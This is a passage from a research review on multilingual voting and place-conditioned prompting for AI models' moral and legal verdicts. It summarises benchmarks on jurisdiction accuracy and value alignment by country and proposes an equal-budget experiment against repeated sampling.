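This leaves only the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the pool, which is lowest when each language's split matches the pool's. Answers would then agree across languages, but they would reflect the model's own split, which may differ from the split among people in a given place.

Prompts that name no place need separate treatment. The developer can exclude them from agreement training or train the model to ask for the place, which requires sorting the questions beforehand. Nobody seems to have tested either version of this reward. The main uncertainty is whether the model's answers for different places would stay distinct during training, since the same weights produce all of them.

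### How well models answer legal questions for a named place

When a user doesn't name a place, the model often assumes one. Wang and Suresh gave seven models 60 short topics, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", in English and Chinese, and a bilingual annotator labelled the country that each of 2,520 answers assumed. With no added instructions, most answers were general or compared several countries. When the researchers told the models to give a single best answer, 74.5% of the English answers used American rules and 53.3% of the Chinese answers used China's. All seven models, from American and Chinese developers, showed the same tendency.

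That instruction is much like a developer's requirement that the model answer "permitted" or "not permitted". When no place is named, requiring a verdict removes the caution the model might otherwise have shown. However, the prompts were bare noun phrases, and real users often mention details that reveal the country.

Naming the place works well on multiple-choice questions. In *CrossLex*, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.7-Max each chose the right answer 98% to 100% of the time when the question named China, California or Germany. These scores are probably too high, because the benchmark kept only questions on which three models had agreed about both the answer and its legal source, and those three included models closely related to two of the ones tested. Small models' accuracy varied much more between places. Qwen3 8B scored 94.8% on Chinese law and 57.1% on German law.

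The same four leading models did much worse when one prompt covered all three places and they had to match each place to its conclusion. Claude got all three matches right 86.9% of the time, Qwen3.7-Max 71.8%, GPT-5.6 43.7% and Gemini 40.5%. When GPT-5.6 and Gemini failed, they usually got every place wrong, which suggests that the answer format may have caused some of the errors. Either way, a developer who wants a table of verdicts should ask about each place in a separate prompt and assemble the table with software.

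Right answers also came with weak citations. On questions about one place, the leading models scored only 46% to 60% on a measure that credits each right answer in proportion to how well its citations match the correct ones. Adding retrieved legal texts to the prompt improved these scores only slightly.

The quality of legal answers also depends on which place the prompt names. *Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025) rewrote 100 legal problems from Reddit to fit any country, then asked three models from late 2024 to name and summarise the relevant law in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. Lawyers checked the most common of ten responses against the text of the law.

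| Place | Any error | Major error |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% |
| London | 55% | 37% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% |

"Any error" includes citing a neighbouring subsection, so the rate of major errors better indicates how often a user would be misled. The researchers suspect that models know less about places with less legal text online. All 32 responses that cited the New South Wales tenancy act contained an error, compared with 39% of those that cited Australia's federal employment act. Newer models probably make fewer errors, but the gap between large and small jurisdictions may remain.

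Curran and colleagues also found that the errors became rarer as more of the ten responses were identical (rank correlation −0.89). This supports withholding a legal verdict when the responses split. The agreement threshold should be set separately for each place, because a majority that is reliable for California may not be reliable for New South Wales.

A question in Chinese may fall under Taiwanese law. *TW-LegalBench* (2026) tested 13 models on court cases, and the best one cited the right statutes less than 10% of the time. On open-ended questions, models trained on more Traditional Chinese or Taiwanese legal text did better than larger general models. For a small jurisdiction, a developer may gain more from training on local text than from adding languages to the vote.

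### How well models reflect the values of a named country

Work on values began with survey questions. In 2023, Durmus and colleagues built GlobalOpinionQA from World Values Survey and Pew Research Center questions. They found that models' default answers were closest to opinions in the United States and parts of Western Europe. When they asked models how someone from a particular country would respond, the models sometimes justified their answers with stereotypes.

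*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of test on four recent models, with 101 survey questions and 13 combinations of language and country. It compared each model's answer to an English prompt that named no country with its answers to four other prompts. The table shows how much closer each of the four prompts brought the model to the survey answers, from original distances of 0.31 to 0.37. A negative number means the model moved further away.

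| Model | Local language, no country | User is from the country | Model plays someone from the country | Model predicts how someone there would answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Changing only the language brought three of the four models no closer to local opinion. Naming the country usually helped, most of all when the prompt asked for a prediction. Even then, GPT-5.4 and Gemini closed only about a fifth of the distance. Some distance is unavoidable because the model gives one answer while people in a country disagree. Gemini's result is less certain than GPT-5.4's because Gemini gave a usable answer to only 79% of the prediction prompts.

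The gains were largest on religion, gender roles and work, and smaller on democracy and trust in institutions. A developer who wants to know what people in Jordan think should therefore ask the model to predict their views. That is a different task from advising a Jordanian user, who may disagree with most of the country.

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compares advice from AI models with survey scores for ten countries. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash responded to ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage. The prompts were in English and in local languages, with and without a sentence such as "I am from India". Two other models rated the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist), and these ratings were compared with the survey scores.

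The advice was more individualist than the survey answers by 0.76 points on average, and by 1.85 points for Nigeria. These figures are rough estimates, because a survey question about divorce was the benchmark for advice about arranged marriage, and the two judges' ratings correlated at only 0.58.

His comparison of languages doesn't depend on the survey scores. When both versions named the country, switching from English to the local language made Claude's advice 0.14 points more collectivist and Gemini's 0.14 points more individualist, while GPT-5.4 showed no clear shift. Since the country was the same, these shifts come from the language, and a vote within the place should reduce them. Claude and Gemini also shifted in opposite directions, which is further evidence that the shifts don't come from the speakers' values.

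Leaving the country out doesn't produce a neutral answer either. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) tested a system called JEV with Saudi and American personas and with no persona, in Arabic and English. In 15 of 16 combinations of prompt and language, the answers with no persona were closer to the American personas' answers than to the Saudi personas'. The exception was an Arabic prompt about an unnamed person, whose answers were about midway between the two.

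### Objections to conditioning on place

Naming a country can make a model give stereotyped answers. Japan was the only country for which all three models Jeripity Venkata tested gave advice more collectivist than the survey score, which he attributes to outdated images of Japan in the training text. A vote can't correct this if the model gives the same stereotyped answers in every language. On moral questions, the developer can reduce the risk by leaving out nationality and stating the circumstances that matter, such as who depends on whom and what the family has agreed.

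Holding a separate vote for each country also hides minorities within that country. If 62% of people in a country accept divorce, a verdict of "permitted" leaves out the other 38%, so the system should report the split instead. Law can also vary within a country. Family law in India depends partly on a person's religion, so the right law to apply for an Indian user may cover only part of the population.

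Some people belong to several places. A nurse who grew up in Nigeria and works in Manchester may ask whether she owes her parents part of her salary. English law doesn't require this, but neither that fact nor a prediction of what most Nigerians would say answers her question. The system can set out the considerations that people in each country would raise and prompt her to say which of them she recognises.

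Working out which place's rules apply is often difficult. A device's location is wrong for travellers and for anyone asking on behalf of a relative abroad, and some users will object to a system that looks it up. Language is a worse guide, because immigrants, international students and the children of migrants often ask in a language unrelated to the rules they live under. Asking the user is the most reliable method, but people who don't know which fact matters may still give the wrong place, which is another reason to name the assumed place in every answer.

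The hardest objection is that some local norms are harmful. If surveys in a country show that most men think a husband may hit his wife, a column that follows local opinion will return "permitted". Separating law from morals solves this for the legal column, but the moral column still needs a limit on how far it follows local opinion.

### A floor of verdicts that hold everywhere

A floor is a short list of moral verdicts that the system gives in every place, whatever the local vote. It might say that torture, slavery and beating a spouse are wrong. The floor should not change the system's answers about what the law is. If a country's law doesn't punish a husband's violence, a woman there who asks about her rights needs to know that, as well as that the violence is wrong.

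Universalists will want a long list of minimum standards that apply everywhere, and pluralists will want a short one. But a pluralist can accept some minimum standards and still hold that communities may weigh family duty or age differently. Deciding who writes the list is more difficult.

Developers could decide themselves, and they already do by default, since any model has some fixed verdicts after training. But a few companies would then decide for people in every country, and their models already lean towards American opinion.

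Human rights treaties are a better source for a floor, because governments from every region have signed them. Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lists rights that a state may not suspend even in an emergency, including freedom from torture and slavery. A floor taken from that list would be short and hard to dismiss as Western taste. However, governments signed the treaty, and some of them ignore it. Its wording is also general, so lawyers disagree about which treatment counts as "degrading", and it has little bearing on most family quarrels.

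A panel of citizens from many countries could fill some of those gaps, but someone would have to choose the countries and decide how large a majority is enough. Requiring near-unanimity would let a few members keep a serious wrong off the list, while a bare majority could impose one region's views on the rest.

The model's own cross-lingual vote should not set the floor, because it could make universal rules out of the model's quirks, such as the harshness on tax cheating that Vicario and colleagues found in GPT-4o mini.

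For now, the most defensible floor is probably a short list based on the rights that states may not suspend. The developer would publish the list with a source for each item and let outsiders challenge it. Each added item removes some local variation, so a long list would bring back the single worldwide verdict that separate votes were supposed to avoid.

The developer also has to test whether the floor holds in particular cases. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026), a pilot study, reports that models do much worse on legal tasks that need several steps of reasoning than on those that need only recall. A model may state that torture is always wrong and still excuse it in a story that never uses the word. The test should therefore describe the acts without naming the right they violate. Testing 20 such cases in seven languages and ten places takes 1,400 prompts, and neither language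 nor place should account for any disagreement among the answers.

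## Compare against repeated sampling in one language

A vote over ten answers in each of seven languages takes 70 runs of the model. Seventy runs in English would also make the verdict more stable, and they would need no translation. A developer should credit the other six languages only with any improvement over those 70 English runs.

A fair test gives every method the same budget and has at least three arms:

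- **Repeats:** the developer asks the same prompt many times in one language.
- **Paraphrases:** the developer stays in that language but words the question differently each time.
- **Languages:** the developer translates the question and takes one answer in each language.

The paraphrases are a control, because translation changes the wording as well as the language. If sampling in several languages beats repeated sampling in one language but only matches paraphrasing, the gain came from varied wording.

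Two methods that generate the same number of answers may use different numbers of tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes), because some languages need more tokens per answer. The 14-billion-parameter model that Elhady and colleagues trained averaged 135 tokens per maths answer in English and 251 in Telugu. One answer in each of their 11 languages took 2,057 tokens, enough for 15 answers in English. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* compares methods by their total tokens, including all prompts, all answers and the step that combines the answers.

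### How much stability needs no second language

Suppose a model says "permitted" in 70% of its runs on a question. Two single answers match with probability $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$. If each user instead gets the majority of 11 runs, that majority is "permitted" with probability

$$\sum_{k=6}^{11}\binom{11}{k}\,0.7^k\,0.3^{11-k} \approx 0.922$$

Two such majorities match with probability $0.922^2 + 0.078^2$, about 0.86. The calculation would be the same if the 11 runs were in 11 different languages and each had a 70% chance of producing "permitted".

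| Share of runs saying "permitted" | Two single answers match | Two majorities of 11 match |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 52% | 63% |
| 70% | 58% | 86% |
| 80% | 68% | 98% |
| 90% | 82% | 99.9% |

Fifteen answers in English cost as much as 11 in different languages, and with 15 the 86% would rise to about 90%. Setting the temperature to zero gives most of the stability with one run, but the verdict then depends on one line of reasoning, which may not lead to the model's most common answer.

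Repeated sampling makes the answer in each language more consistent, but it does not make the languages agree with each other and can drive them further apart. For the model that answers "not permitted" 80% of the time in English and 40% of the time in Swahili, a single English answer matches a single Swahili answer 44% of the time. With the majority answer from 11 samples in each language, English gives "not permitted" 99% of the time and Swahili 25% of the time, so the two match 25% of the time.

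*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram, 2026) found a related pattern in agents, models that solve tasks by calling tools in sequence. The study gave agents the same tasks in 41 languages and compared their sequences of tool calls. Each task was run twice in each language, changing only the random seed, so that comparisons within a language and between languages contained the same sampling noise. Across four models, lowering the temperature from 0.5 to zero raised similarity within a language from 0.70 to 0.84 but left similarity between languages at about 0.60, which shows that random sampling had been hiding part of the effect of language.

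The same two-run design works for verdicts. With two options, the average match rate within two languages, minus the match rate between them, equals the square of the difference in how often each language picks a given option. In the example, two English answers match 68% of the time and two Swahili answers match 52% of the time, for an average of 60%. An English answer and a Swahili answer match 44% of the time. The difference is 0.16, the square of the 40-point gap (0.40) between the languages. If this difference is close to zero over many questions, the two languages favor each option about equally often, and answers in the second language add no more than extra samples in the first would.

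Running each question twice also gives an upper limit on how many answers voting in one language can change. If the two runs match on 95% of two-option questions, a majority vote of any size will differ from a single answer on at most 5% of them. A developer can check this without labels before paying for more runs.

Labels are needed to tell whether the steadier verdicts are better. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) notes that repeated calls may agree because the system reliably makes the same mistake. For example, two models could both be right 70% of the time. If one is right in 70% of its runs on every question, a majority vote over 11 runs raises its accuracy to 92%. If the other is always right on 70% of the questions and always wrong on the rest, voting leaves it at 70%. Single-run accuracy can't distinguish the two models, but pairs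 of runs can, because both answers are right 49% of the time for the model that varies and 70% of the time for the one that doesn't.

### Which errors each arm can catch

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Repeats | Paraphrases | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unlucky draw on a question the model usually gets right | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it usually gets it right in most of them |
| One misleading phrase | No | Yes | Often, though translation can add new ones |
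| A gap or error in one language's training text | No | Rarely | Yes, if most of the other languages are right |
| An error that all the languages share | No | No | No |

If a model gives a wrong answer with probability $p_k$ and the right one with a smaller probability $p_1$, *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) shows that the chance of a vote over $N$ samples picking the right one is below

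$$e^{-N\left(\sqrt{p_k}-\sqrt{p_1}\right)^2}$$

With a 70/30 split towards the wrong verdict and 100 samples, that is about 0.02%.

Sometimes none of the sampled answers is right. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) sampled 16 answers to each of 150 questions from three models. The majority answer was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one of the 16 was right 87.7% of the time. When the majority was wrong, the right answer was among the samples only 43% of the time. In the other 57% of those cases, no method of choosing among the samples could have found it. Generating more answers by another method could, but according to the paper, this can also replace correct majority answers with wrong ones.

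Evidence suggests that wording within a single language affects models' answers to moral questions. When Huang and colleagues changed a question's key word, such as "wrong" or "right", the models' lettered choices changed 27% of the time and their judgements in free sentences changed 8% of the time. Rerunning one version of the prompt would not remove this effect. It would not reliably reveal it either, because variation between reruns of a story was only weakly correlated (rank correlation 0.25) with disagreement between different ways of reading the answers.

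Whether a second language helps depends on where the error lies. Suppose a developer has five runs to spend on a legal question:

| How often the model is right on this question | Majority of five English runs is right | Majority of one run in each of five languages is right |
|---|---|---|
| 30% in English, 80% in the four others | 16% | 87% |
| 80% in English, 55% in the four others | 94% | 69% |

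The first row might describe a question about a foreign statute that English websites often misreport. The second might describe one that English text covers well and text in the other languages barely mentions. Without labels, the developer can't tell which row applies.

### When other languages add only translation noise

A model may answer a Hindi question by working in English. In every benchmark that Mukherjee and colleagues adapted from public datasets, the agents they tested used translation more than any other tool. About 99% of the characters in the agents' written reasoning were ASCII, the basic character set used for English, even when the question was in Hindi script. Fewer than 1% complied when told to stop going through English. A Hindi answer produced this way is largely an English answer with an extra translation step, and a mistake in that step affects only the Hindi answer.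 These were tool-using tasks, and the models may handle a moral story differently.

Adding languages also mostly adds noise when the model knows less in them. Gao and colleagues explain that only a few languages supply the additional right answers, especially when the majority is wrong, so adding languages to the vote makes it harder for those answers to win. Poor translation doesn't seem to have been the problem, since human and machine translations gave voting accuracy within about half a point of each other with four randomly chosen languages. But those were science questions, and translation may matter more for moral questions, where the answer can depend on a single word.

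A fourth arm can separate translation errors from the model's own weakness in a language. The developer translates the English question into Swahili and back, then asks the result in English. This version contains any changes the translator made, but the model reads and answers it in English. If accuracy falls as much as it does in Swahili, translation errors are probably the cause. If accuracy holds, the model itself is weaker in Swahili.

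### Training on one language's own answers

The cleanest evidence on training is a comparison of the three versions of Elhady and colleagues' agreement reward, using the same questions and the same number of samples. The table gives average accuracy on translated school maths problems.

| Rewarded for matching | 1.5 billion parameters | Gain | 7 billion parameters | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.1% | | 44.2% | |
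| Its answers in the same language | 38.7% | +5.6 | 48.8% | +4.6 |
| Its English answers | 40.4% | +7.3 | 61.0% | +16.8 |
| Answers from all languages combined | 40.9% | +7.8 | 59.6% | +15.4 |

(The paper's main results put the last 7B figure at 59.3%.)

In the small model, agreement within each language produced about 70% of the gain from pooling all the languages. In the larger model it produced only 30%, and the rest required another language. English alone did slightly better than pooling in the larger model, which Elhady and colleagues attribute to English being at least 18 points more accurate than any other language before training. The larger model's gain seems to come mostly from its best language, and is little evidence of whether a majority of languages gives better answers.

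The same-language version is also not quite a one-language method, because the model still trained in every language at once and a change in German could alter the English answers. In this version, the larger model's English accuracy fell from 78.6% to 66.0%.

Elhady and colleagues also measured the effect of voting. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's results when it takes the most common of 1, 8 or 32 answers.

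| Answers per question | Original model, in the question's language | Original model, translating into English first | Model trained on the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.2% | 46.4% | 59.3% |
| 8 | 47.9% | 50.4% | 59.8% |
| 32 | 50.8% | 57.7% | 62.4% |

Voting over 32 answers in the question's own language gained 6.6 points. Translating into English and then voting gained 13.5, nearly as much as training did with one answer. For the 14-billion-parameter model, however, translating and voting raised the score only from 55.2% to 65.0%, while the trained version scored 76.9% with one answer.

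The paper reports an 18.2-point gain for the trained 7B model, but that figure compares 32 answers from the trained model with a single answer from the original. Against a 32-answer vote from the original, the gain is 11.6 points. The same change of baseline lowers the 14B model's gain from 24.3 points to 18.2.

### Votes with equal numbers of answers

Gao and colleagues ran the three arms on hard science questions, with four answers per question in each arm. The repeats and paraphrases were in English, and the languages were chosen at random from 17. The table gives the accuracy of the majority vote and, in brackets, the share of questions on which at least one of the four answers was right.

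| Model | Repeats | Paraphrases | Four languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 53.6% (65.9%) | 52.8% (66.7%) | 51.7% (70.0%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.8% (66.4%) | 51.6% (68.7%) | 48.8% (70.2%) |
| R1-Distill-Llama 70B | 62.9% (74.3%) | 59.9% (71.1%) | 60.0% (75.5%) |

Asking in four languages most often produced at least one right answer, but voting across those answers was never the most accurate method. Well-chosen languages could beat repeated sampling in one language. The best set, using machine translation, scored 54.4% with Llama, against 50.4% for the best set of repeats. However, the researchers chose the best sets using results on the test questions, which a developer wouldn't have for new questions. Having a language model pick the best of the four answers was usually worse than voting.

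*Best-of-L* (Rajaee, Choenni and colleagues, 2026) compared eight answers in one language with one answer in each of eight languages, on translated school maths problems. It left out Swahili, Telugu and Bengali because models do poorly in them, and leaving them out should have favoured the multilingual vote.

| Model | Eight answers in English | Eight answers in one language, averaged over languages | One answer in each of eight languages |
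|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-Expanse 8B | 84.0% | 68.0% | 79.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.8% | 71.6% | 73.4% |
| Ministral 8B | 87.2% | 70.3% | 78.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 89.2% | 74.4% | 84.4% |
| Phi-3 7B | 92.8% | 74.2% | 89.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 79.2% | 63.0% | 68.8% |

(The paper prints 58.3% as Aya's average, but its scores for the eight languages average 68.0%.)

In all six models, the multilingual vote beats the average single language but loses to English. A Thai speaker using Llama 3.1 would get 59.2% from eight Thai answers and 73.4% from the vote across languages, so adding languages helps. Translating the question into English and voting among English answers might help more. However, the 84.8% for English comes from questions written in English, and a translated question would probably do somewhat worse.

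Rajaee and colleagues also trained a small model to score solutions as right or wrong and kept the highest-scoring one. With only a few samples, choosing among answers in different languages beat choosing among English answers. The advantage shrank as the number of samples grew, and with eight samples English was ahead in every model. They trained the scoring model on about 88,000 solutions marked against known answers, which contested moral questions don't have.

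Using several languages works better for facts that a model learned mainly in one of them. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On questions about things that have a Wikipedia article in only one of the tested languages, reasoning in the question's language raised accuracy by 6 points over answering directly, and reasoning in English raised it by 9. Accuracy rose by 15 points when the model first reasoned about where the fact came from and then chose a language to reason in. This took about as much compute as reasoning in the question's language. On more general facts, the three gains were 7, 12 and 16 points.

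The 15- and 16-point gains came from a single line of reasoning in a well-chosen language, without any vote. For a question about German inheritance law, the equivalent would be to draw every sample in German. Any test of a multilingual vote on legal questions therefore needs to compare it with sampling only in the language of the law.

### An experiment on moral and legal questions

A limited search found no study that compares sampling in several languages with repeated sampling in one, at an equal budget, on moral or legal questions. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), which uses legal documents, has the closest design. It compares votes of three answers from one repeated condition with votes of three from different conditions. It averages over all 220 ways of choosing three answers from 12 repeats, and over all 108 ways of choosing answers from three of the four conditions, so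 that one lucky set of answers doesn't decide the result. Unreadable answers still count towards the size of the vote, and a vote without a strict majority counts as wrong.

The same bookkeeping would suit an experiment that compares four ways of collecting answers: repeating the question, paraphrasing it, asking it in 11 languages, and translating it into another language and back before asking it in the original language. Each method would collect 22 answers per question, enough for two separate votes of 11, with one answer per language in each multilingual vote. The single-language methods should use the language that scores best on a separate set of labelled questions and, for legal questions, also the language of the statute. Because asking in 11 languages will probably use more tokens, the experiment should also score the repeats with enough extra answers to match that token use.

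| Questions | Number | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Settled law, with the place named | 900, split evenly between China, California and Germany | Validated answers, such as those in *CrossLex* |
| Unsettled law, with the place named | 100 | "No verdict", confirmed by a lawyer |
| Moral questions on which surveys find near-agreement | 200 | The shared verdict |
| Contested moral questions | 200 | Judgements by native speakers of several languages, with no single right answer |

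That makes 1,400 questions and 123,200 answers, before the extra runs for the law's own language and the token adjustment.

The 900 settled questions are enough to give the experiment an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point accuracy gap between two arms. That takes about 870 questions if the arms differ in correctness on 10% of them. With 200 questions, the experiment could reliably detect only gaps of about 6 points or more, so the results on moral questions would be less precise.

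The experiment should report five measures for each arm:

- **Stability** is the share of questions on which the arm's two votes give the same verdict.
- **Correctness** is the share of settled questions that the vote gets right, with ties and unreadable results counted as wrong.
- **Hedging** is the share of "no verdict" results, reported separately for settled questions, where it should be near zero, and unsettled ones, where it should be high.
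- **Kept variation** in law is the share of issues with opposite rules in two places on which the arm gets both places right. An arm that applies one country's rule everywhere scores zero. On contested moral questions, it is the share of cases in which two groups of native speakers disagree and the arm gives each group its own verdict.
- **Cost** is the total number of tokens, including translation.

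For the contested questions, the developer should run the repeats in each group's own language. A single vote across languages gives both groups the same verdict, so it scores zero on kept variation unless the prompt names the group. The repeats could score higher, but models matched native speakers poorly in Hindi and Arabic, so the repeated answers might differ between groups without matching either one.

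If the 11 languages tie with the repeats on correctness, the developer can drop the translations and keep the cheaper method. If they beat the repeats but tie with the paraphrases, varied wording explains the gain. A win over both would be the first direct evidence that using other languages improves normative verdicts. Such a win is most likely on questions about places whose statutes and commentary are mostly in other languages, but there the 11-language vote would also have to beat 11 answers in the language of the statute.
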